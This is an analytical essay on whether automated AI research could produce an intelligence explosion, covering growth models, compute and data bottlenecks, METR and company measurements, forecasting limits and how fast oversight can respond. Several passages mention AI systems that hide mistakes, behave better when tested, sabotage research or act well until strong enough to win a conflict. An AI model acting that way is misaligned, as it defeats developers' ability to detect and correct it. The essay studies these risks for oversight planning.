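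Chan and colleagues use a related number, the returns to research effort, which they define as r = λ/β. Both r and p are above 1 when λ is larger than β, but they are different quantities. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is 2 but p is only 1.25. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent, which makes them easy to confuse.)

### What the estimates of r imply

The main estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three areas of AI research. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so r and p both happen to be about 1.39.

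Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would become if AI systems took over all the research and nothing else slowed it down. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements alone now take to double the efficiency of training. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks. The equation reaches infinity two months later, so it must become unrealistic around this point, if not earlier.

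The timing is very sensitive to r. If β is 1 and the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after nine months when r is 1.9, after 31 months when it is 1.2, and after ten years when it is 1.05. The data can't distinguish between these cases. The 90% credible intervals for the three areas are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of these include values at which progress would fade.

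The average value of λ is also suspicious. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. But the standard assumption is that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99, just below the threshold. If r is 1.39 and λ is 1, β must be about 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up would take 23 months.

One possible explanation is that compute grew quickly in the same years, so the estimates may attribute progress to research when it came from more compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If the estimates do make this error, r could be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical data suggest.

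Other problems could mean the true value is higher. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as giving an AI system better tools. The model also counts a more capable AI system as a larger number of researchers, but even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research labour by counting published authors, which could bias the result either way.

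These estimates are good enough to show that an explosion is plausible, but they are little help in predicting whether it would take one year or ten. Economists have also tested this kind of model mainly on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, so nobody knows how well it works when improvement is much faster.

### Why the length of each round matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to finish a better AI system before that system can help build the next one. Ord compares this with the howl when a microphone picks up its own speaker. If the microphone is 30 metres from the speaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are too short to notice, but in AI research they can last months.

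The generation time is how long one trip round the loop takes, and it can completely change the result. If every trip takes at least a day, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each trip brings a finite gain, so capability can't become infinite by then, no matter how fast the gains grow.

Ord proves that a true singularity needs two things. Generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, and the gains must add up to more than any limit. If the generations take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time has no limit, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies capability by an astronomical number. If they take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is two months, and adding the same small gain each time is enough for a singularity.

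Growth can therefore keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but would still be finite on every date. In the simple equation, all growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity, but a minimum time for each round prevents this.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each loop of AI improvement. Some loops take seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites its own instructions and tools. But he expects these loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better methods for the main training run take months to show results, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

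He suggests that a take-off could have four phases, which he numbers from 0 to 3:

- In phase 0, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- In phase 1, AI systems do more of the work, generation times fall and growth accelerates.
- In phase 2, generation times reach their floor and growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
- In phase 3, improvements run out and capability levels off.

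The last phase could begin while AI is still well below the limits of intelligence. For example, the software might already be about as good as today's kind of neural network allows, or the company might lack data on skills that people rarely write down.

### What a floor would do, and what a rule could add

Suppose that each generation of AI doubles capability, and that the first five generations take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After 46.5 months, capability is 32 times as high as at the start. If the times kept halving, capability would become infinite at 48 months. But if no generation can take less than one month, capability then doubles every month, which is 4,096-fold growth a year.

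The floor keeps growth from becoming infinite, but growth could still be fast, and it could matter even if it were brief. If software could improve only about 1,000-fold in total, the company would reach that limit five months after reaching the floor.

Suppose a law requires a two-month safety review before a company can use each new generation in its research. The first five generations take 26, 14, 8, 5 and 3.5 months, so capability reaches 32 times its starting level after 56.5 months, ten months later than before. Each later doubling takes three months rather than one, so capability grows 16-fold a year and the rest of the 1,000-fold improvement takes 15 months instead of five.

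The review lengthens the first generation by only 8%, but it triples the length of each generation once generations have reached their minimum length. A fixed delay is therefore useful for steering, because it slows progress most when progress is fastest.

However, the company might keep working during the review and put more improvement into each generation. If each generation brought an eightfold gain instead of a twofold one, four generations a year would again produce 4,096-fold growth, but in larger jumps and with fewer chances to find problems in between. An effective rule would probably have to limit how much capability can rise in each step as well as how often a step can happen. Ord mentions monthly speed limits and compulsory pauses at particular levels of capability.

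### Whether compute would run out

A company can't tell how good most training methods are without trying them, and that takes compute. Suppose a convincing test of a new method needs 1% of the compute for a full training run. A company that sets aside one full run's worth of compute for experiments can then do 100 tests, whether a thousand people or 20 million AI researchers design them. A more efficient algorithm would reduce the compute these tests need, but the company would also use it to train a more advanced model, and a convincing test for that model might again need 1% of a full run.

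Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that an explosion driven by software alone would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It isn't clear that experiments have to grow this much. Researchers can already use very small runs to predict some features of much larger ones, and AI researchers might get better at this.

An Anthropic experiment offers evidence both for and against a fast acceleration of AI research. AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But their result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the experiment did not establish what would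 work at full scale.

AI can also help a company get more out of the chips it has. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, its best model made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The easiest savings in a small test may not exist in a large training run that experts have already spent months improving, so a company would surely gain less than a 52-fold speedup.

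Choosing better experiments would save compute too. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This shows that the models improved, but not that they have better judgement than people, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly.

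Compute looks like the most serious bottleneck, because extra researchers can't create more of it. AI could reduce how much compute each discovery needs, perhaps by a lot, but nobody has shown that it could do so fast enough to keep up with a workforce doubling every few months.

### Whether data would run out

AI developers have trained their models mainly on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can avoid this problem by attempting many tasks and learning from the attempts that pass an automatic check. This method partly works for AI research too, since an AI system can change some training code, run it and see whether the result is better.

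Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement about how far this would go. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects automated researchers to find ways of learning from much less data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the experience Waymo's driverless cars needed. Davidson thinks a system that learned this efficiently would need only a little real-world data to master a new field.

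Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, doubts that AI could learn everything it needed this way, because some of the data doesn't exist yet. Running a huge computing cluster or coordinating dozens of research projects takes knowledge that people have gained from experience but never written down. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. Even then, he thinks, AI developers would need months of recordings, and their first attempt would fail. He thinks many small delays like this could lengthen the take-off by several years.

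The head of a company that builds training tasks for AI developers also told Transformer that a shortage of experts slows the work. For instance, to train models to resist malicious instructions, his company needs people who are very good at attacking models, and there are few to hire.

Reed's argument is stronger for chipmaking than for software research. AI companies already have detailed records of their own code, experiments and failures, and AI systems now add to them every day. A shortage of data could therefore delay AI's mastery of factories or medicine by years while slowing AI research much less. If so, AI systems might for a time be far better than people at building AI but not at everything else, and people could use that time to respond.

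### Whether some research tasks would resist automation

If people still had to do some of the research, their speed would limit the whole process, as Amdahl's law implies. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which automation can still produce explosive progress if it spreads through software and hardware research quickly enough. The model doesn't establish how long the hardest tasks will resist automation. That depends on actual AI systems, and the evidence is mixed.

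In March 2026, AI systems did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with no more than broad supervision from people. By August, that share had risen to 26%, according to Chan and colleagues. Naam points out that Anthropic's figures show no cases of AI completing such work entirely on its own. This offers only limited reassurance, because one person setting goals for hundreds of AI systems could oversee a great deal of research.

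Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives more weight to the figures that OpenAI published in September. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They had 80% reliability on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the July result was similar to the average for January to July. By comparison, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had 80% reliability on METR coding tasks of three hours. Naam adds that the length of the tasks OpenAI's models could do with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied.

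Small failure rates add up quickly when nobody corrects the mistakes. An AI system with an 86% chance of succeeding at each task has only about a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row. Real systems can do better by checking their work and trying again. They can also speed up research with some human help, since a person who has to step in on only one task in seven still saves a lot of time.

These figures are part of Naam's case that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate a productivity gain of about 9% against a threshold of 15%, which means the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. The two calculations may not measure the loop's strength in the same way, but the difference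 matters because a gap of 1.7 times could close soon if recent trends continued, while a gap of 5 to 10 times would probably leave more time to prepare. Naam says that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed.

### What companies have measured so far

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

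The main evidence cited for an acceleration at Anthropic is the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If so, help from AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

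The figure of 1.9 depends quite heavily on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Overall, METR judged that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

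The pace can also double without a self-improvement loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on the original index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to models that reason step by step. A new training method can therefore have as large an effect as the one METR measured. If there is a loop, the pace should keep increasing as AI does more of the work, but one year of data is too little to show that.

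Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls, those who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately.

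Even with an accurate figure for individual productivity, it would be hard to estimate how much faster research would progress. Anthropic's engineers now add eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the rest of their work limits how much this can achieve. A team that can write code with less effort may just test more bad ideas.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that the overall pace of progress would double if research staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic has suggested that doubling it would take about a 40-fold speed-up, roughly ten times the effect it was then seeing. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of labour, a genuine 12-fold speed-up in labour would make progress 2.9 times as fast on Redwood's assumption and 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's. METR's range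 of 1.3 to 3 includes both.

OpenAI's data show an even sharper change, although AI may have had less to do with it. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November, reports how well the company's models predict unseen text from its own code after pretraining, the main stage of training. A lower score, called the loss, is better. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics. METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as between 2022 and 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

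However, the earlier period makes the recent acceleration look larger. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of OpenAI's progress then came from later stages of training. He also reports Ord's concern that the way OpenAI measured the loss may have produced the curve's shape. OpenAI attributes the recent acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation.

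AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's newest models, and OpenAI thinks pretraining could see many advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, as mathematics did this year. The comparison is informative because AI's progress in mathematics was so sudden, but new training methods, unlike proofs, usually require experiments. If compute is the main bottleneck, its effect should be especially noticeable in pretraining.

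Together, the measurements make it hard to believe that AI has little effect on the pace of AI research, but they don't show that the effect can sustain itself. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

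### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to increase only the amount of AI labour. A company could give several groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same compute for experiments, but make some groups ten times as large as others. If the larger groups made hardly any more progress, compute would be the limit. If they did much better, the company could repeat the test with its next model to see whether improvements were becoming harder to find. This test would also avoid the main weakness of the historical estimates of r, which is that compute and the number of researchers grew together.

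A second test would show whether small experiments are enough. Before each large training run, researchers could record what they predict about it from small runs and how much compute those small runs used. If the predictions stayed accurate as the gap in size between the small and large runs grew, compute would be much less of an obstacle to faster research.

Companies could also publish information they already have. Chan and colleagues want to know how developers divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, since estimates of the returns depend on it. Ord suggests that governments require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage when models practise on tasks with checkable answers. A steady fall from six months to two would be an important warning even if benchmark scores looked normal.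 No such measurement could prove that an explosion was coming, because the returns could still change later, but several together could rule out some of the more extreme possibilities.

Some of the best evidence may already exist but not be public. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the analysis of bottlenecks. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of that report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

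Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, because a precise account of which bottlenecks matter would also help others remove them. Regulators could avoid it by examining the evidence in confidence and publishing only their conclusions, but everyone else would then have to trust the regulators' judgement, as they now have to trust METR's.

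## How far the course of a take-off can be predicted

Better data on AI research would help forecasters, but they have at least three separate things to predict: whether a take-off will happen, whether anyone will notice when it starts, and where it will lead. A forecaster could correctly predict a take-off for 2029 and still miss its start because it began inside a company. Even a forecaster who spotted the start within a week might not know what the resulting systems would do.

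### How small errors grow

The growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, shows why it is hard to predict whether and when progress will explode. Suppose software quality A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. If p is above 1, A reaches infinity after 1/(p − 1) years. That is 10 years if p is 1.1, two years if it is 1.5, and about 1.1 years if it is 1.9.

Errors in p matter most near the threshold. If p is estimated at 1.1 but could be 0.1 higher or lower, A might reach infinity in five years or never. With the same uncertainty around an estimate of 1.9, A would reach infinity in 12 to 15 months. Errors in k matter much less, since an estimate that is 10% too low makes the predicted time to infinity only about 11% too long.

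Waiting for more data helps less than one might hope, because very different futures start out looking alike:

| p | A after six months | A after one year | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 2.59 | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.87 | After 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | After 2 years |
| 1.9 | 1.94 | 12.9 | After 1.1 years |

After a year, the first two rows differ by only 11%. Researchers would struggle to measure a difference that small, given that METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. But after nine years, A would be about 600 in one case and 10 billion in the other.

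### What measurements of growth can miss

Those calculations assume that p never changes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord warns that without a strong assumption of this kind, returns observed over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Whether growth explodes depends on its whole path, including the part that hasn't happened yet. Progress could accelerate for two years and then plateau because the current methods have run out of improvements, or it could be slow for two years just before a breakthrough.

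Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against one. He would also look at how the returns have been changing and at how far and how quickly companies could shorten the generation time.

He also warns that the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which players use for their ratings. But every 400 extra Elo points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves its odds by 78% a year.

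The same progress can look steady or exponential depending on which measure people use to look for a take-off. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, goes with a doubling in the length of the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time. By that rule, a steady gain of 15 points a year would be a straight line on the index but an eightfold increase each year in task length.

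A true singularity would still show up on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. But some measures could become infinite without anything very dramatic happening. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes would be infinite, even though its success rate had only risen to 100% and it might still be bad at other things. Ord thinks METR's measure of task length is somewhat like this, so he considers it a poor way to detect an intelligence explosion.

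### How forecasts have done so far

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is probably the most detailed forecast to test. In it, AI systems take over coding and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Scores on a well-known coding test were far behind. The forecast was a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

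That record is respectable for such a bold scenario, but even a modest error in pace shifts the dates a lot. At 65% of the predicted pace, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved the take-off to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Other people have compared the scenario with events and reached almost opposite conclusions. Zvi thinks METR's findings at Anthropic put AI research several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Naam calculates that the original scenario overestimates the length of research tasks AI can do in practice by a factor of more than 100. At Google, AI is 80% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes, even shorter than at OpenAI.

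Both could be right, because one is about the pace of improvement and the other is about how well AI handles messy work. It is also unclear how reassuring a hundredfold gap is, since it amounts to only about seven doublings. AI would close the gap in a little over two years if task lengths double every four months, or in seven years if they double once a year.

Most forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. Someone who expected what they promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done fairly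 well.

It can be hard to say whether a forecast came true. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. In its November update, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on their own at 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. Whether that makes a competent intern depends on how often one expects an intern to succeed.

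Forecasts that look decades ahead have been less accurate, even when their reasoning was good. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute AGI would need and when developers would have it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her assumptions have held up well, but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late. Adding self-improvement to the model in 2023 moved the date only from 2053 to 2043.

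All these results are about the approach to a take-off, and they are much weaker evidence about the take-off itself, because nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of one. An accurate prediction of OpenAI's revenue, for example, is very weak evidence that superintelligence will follow automated coding within a year. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few forecasts whose outcomes are known, so it is hard to tell which methods deserve trust.

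### What the experts disagree about

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025: seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, and five others from industry and nonprofits. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

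They disagreed much more about how AI would get there. Those at AI companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Company researchers said earlier arguments for a slowdown had turned out to be false. Sceptics replied that AI companies have to impress investors, which encourages them to exaggerate. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the split may not match opinion in the field.

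Many also described evidence that would change their minds, such as AI that could do 40-hour tasks. According to Naam, Todd used Anthropic's capability index about a year later to estimate that the best models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But OpenAI's agents were still failing at most of the company's real tasks of four to eight hours. The milestone had seemed clear in 2025, but how to measure it was now disputed too.

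Forecasts still differed widely in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

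The disagreement over dates matters less for preparation than it might seem. A government that accepted Erdil's forecast would still face a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years, which is too high to ignore.

### Whether anyone would notice the start

The public might learn about a take-off late, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. The productivity gains METR described at Anthropic came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Zvi notes that someone who saw only the public models could believe there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace, but the internal models make that hard to believe.

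Companies may also keep models to themselves for longer as the models become more useful for research. Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release AI that could substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep it internal, four expected them to release it, and six thought it would depend. The reasons for keeping it internal included protecting a lead over competitors and saving scarce compute. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. The main reason to expect a release was that companies need revenue and investors.

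Chan and colleagues warn that current reporting rules either don't properly cover the use of AI in companies' own research or don't say what companies should report. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from March 2026, proposes 14 indicators that could fill this gap:

| Indicator | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | How much research AI could do, and whether it is improving faster at safety or capabilities work |
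| Comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the results |
| Drills in which AI tries to sabotage research | How much a company's checks would catch |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How closely people need to watch the AI |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | How fast the software is improving |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Where AI helps most |
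| Surveys of AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the important choices |
| Records of how researchers spend their time | How much time they spend checking AI's work |
| Share of AI-produced work with defects | How many errors get past the checks |
| Number and severity of attempts by AI to subvert real research | Whether the need for oversight is growing |
| Number of human researchers and the spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing researchers, and who is left to check it |
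| How a company divides its compute among activities | Whether more of it is running AI researchers |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour |
| List of actions AI may take with or without approval | How much freedom AI has |

Each of these can mislead by itself. Companies might cut staff as AI takes over work, but they might also hire more people to supervise it. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of new hires. Compute's share of spending could rise simply because chips became more expensive. Leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so they may behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

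None of the 14 directly measures self-sustaining acceleration, but some combinations would be much more informative. For example, a regulator could compare the fall in compute requirements with the growth in staff and spending. If software improved faster and faster while staff and compute stayed flat, that would be a strong sign that the take-off had begun. In practice, companies are increasing both, so the regulator would have to estimate how fast software would have improved without those increases.

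This is already causing disagreement. METR thinks AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. More access would help, though METR had a lot and still found several plausible interpretations for much of the evidence. Economists often don't agree that a recession has started until months later, and the start of a take-off could also become clear only in hindsight.

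Regulators would also need the figures often. The value of the AI tools that a typical OpenAI researcher used each day rose by 62% between September and October, to $2,400 at list prices. One month's rise doesn't establish a trend, but an annual report could miss a change like that.

### What can be known about greater minds

People who notice that a take-off has started may still be unable to predict its course. In *What is the Singularity?*, the opening part of his essay, Vinge (1993) argued that no existing model of the world is good enough to predict what happens once there are minds greater than ours.

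People can't expect to work out a superintelligence's plans in detail, for the same reason they can't predict every move of a much better chess player. If they could predict every move, they could play just as well by making those moves themselves.

You can predict that the better player will probably win a game. In the same way, people may be able to predict some things about a superintelligence without understanding how it thinks. It would need energy and computing hardware, and almost any goal would give it a reason to acquire more. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it, and might find chaotic systems and other agents impossible to predict. Governments could use such predictions, for instance by watching who buys chips and electricity.

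These predictions don't settle the questions people care about most. A system that aimed to cure every disease and one that aimed to get rid of people would both need a lot of electricity, so people would have to know the systems' aims to tell them apart. Patients can't predict each movement of a surgeon's hand, but they can be fairly confident about the surgeon's aim. If developers could be equally confident about an AI system's aims, Vinge's limit would matter much less. Without that confidence, a prediction that the system will achieve its aims is hardly reassuring.

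### Steering without a forecast of the destination

People often steer a process without knowing exactly where it will end up. A company that checks its AI systems often enough can correct a fault in them without knowing what they will be like in five years.

Suppose a bad habit, such as hiding mistakes, becomes 10% more common each week as AI systems train their successors, and each check by the developers halves it. If they check every five weeks, the habit grows by 61% between checks and then falls to 81% of its level after the previous check, so it gradually disappears. If they check every ten weeks, it grows 2.6-fold and falls only to 1.3 times that level, so it keeps getting more common. To stop the habit from spreading, the developers can wait at most a little over seven weeks between checks. If research speeds up and the habit grows twice as fast, that limit halves.

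The people in this example need to know how quickly the problem could grow before the next check, but not where the take-off will lead. Short-range forecasts like this are much easier to make than forecasts of superintelligence, and developers can test them against results every few weeks. The forecasts can still fail if progress jumps suddenly.

Frequent correction also requires that people can see an error while they can still fix it. A system that behaved well only until it was strong enough to win a conflict would pass every check until it was too late to correct it. People can't correct an irreversible choice, such as giving an AI system permanent power to enforce a treaty, so they have to judge its long-term effects before they make it. If they can't do that with any confidence, they have a good reason to delay the choice or give it an expiry date. Irreversible choices therefore require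 something close to a prediction of the end state, which steering doesn't generally require.

For other decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. Sarma and colleagues likewise want governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and to decide which events would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for work done with only broad human supervision measures something slightly different, but it is rising fast and was 26% in August. A government that wanted to use the second event as a trigger would therefore have to agree soon on how to define it.

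The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether fixed "red lines" of this sort are a good idea. One called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because everyone can see when somebody crosses one. Another pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger people are worried about. Several preferred mandatory reporting and rules that could change as AI did. A government could combine fixed red lines with flexible rules by deciding in advance what it will do when several indicators move together, and reviewing the thresholds every few months.

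Since nobody can predict the start of a take-off precisely, any trigger for a response will sometimes be too early or too late. If missing the start would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile once the chance that a take-off has begun is above about 2%. But false alarms can make people less willing to respond the next time. An early trigger should therefore lead to a fairly minor step, such as a closer inspection of the company, and a pause should require stronger evidence.

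## Whether decisions can be made in time

To correct a process that grows by itself, people have to measure it, decide what to do and act before the problem grows too large to fix. Spotting a take-off on its first day would achieve little if the response took a year. In 17 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, AI researchers worried that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

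### What a delay costs

If something doubles at a steady rate, then during a delay it grows by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time)

Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every four months, and a government takes 12 months to notice a problem, agree on a rule and enforce it. By then, the measure has grown eightfold. If it doubles every month instead, it grows 4,096-fold in the same 12 months.

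For example, officials might start writing a rule for AI systems that can do one day's work unaided. In the slower case, the systems can do eight days' work by the time the rule takes effect. In the faster case, they can do 4,096 days' work, which would take a person about 16 years. The faster trend might well not last 12 months, but the rule could be badly out of date long before then.

Speeding up one stage has a limited effect. Suppose the government takes three of the 12 months to notice the problem, six to agree on a rule and three to enforce it. If it cuts the second stage to one month, the measure grows 3.4-fold instead of eightfold in the slower case, but still grows 128-fold in the faster case. To limit growth in the faster case to a single doubling, the government would have to complete all three stages in a month.

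### The limit engineers face

Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, used a broomstick to explain this problem in "Respect the Unstable" (2003). Most people can balance a long stick upright on one hand. A shorter stick falls faster, and below about a foot and a half it becomes much harder to balance, because the eye, brain and arm can't correct it quickly enough.

This limit comes from the physical parts of the system, so better mathematics can't remove it. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was so unstable at some speeds that flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. Its sensors were fast enough, but its computers and its flexible body were not. Several teams tried to design a controller with the usual safety margins, but all of them failed, so the aircraft needed a special exemption to fly.

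Stein's rule of thumb is that a controller should be able to respond at least ten times as fast as the system runs away. For the X-29, the ratio was less than seven. If the rule applied to an AI capability that doubled every four months, people would have to respond within about two and a half weeks, or within about four days if it doubled every month. The rule is for machines that need constant small corrections, so it is too strict for a government that only has to stop something once. But the rule suggests that adjusting the pace of a take-off from week to week would be much harder than halting it.

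Controllers also have limited power, so they can recover only if the error is still fairly small when they respond. Suppose rogue AI agents double the number of online accounts they control every day, and defenders can close 1,000 accounts a day. If the agents have 900 accounts when the defenders start, the number falls to 800, 600 and then 200, and the defenders close the rest on the fourth day. If the defenders start one day later, the agents have 1,800 accounts. The number then rises to 2,600 and 4,200, and defenders closing accounts at the same rate never catch up.

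### Why people can control a reactor

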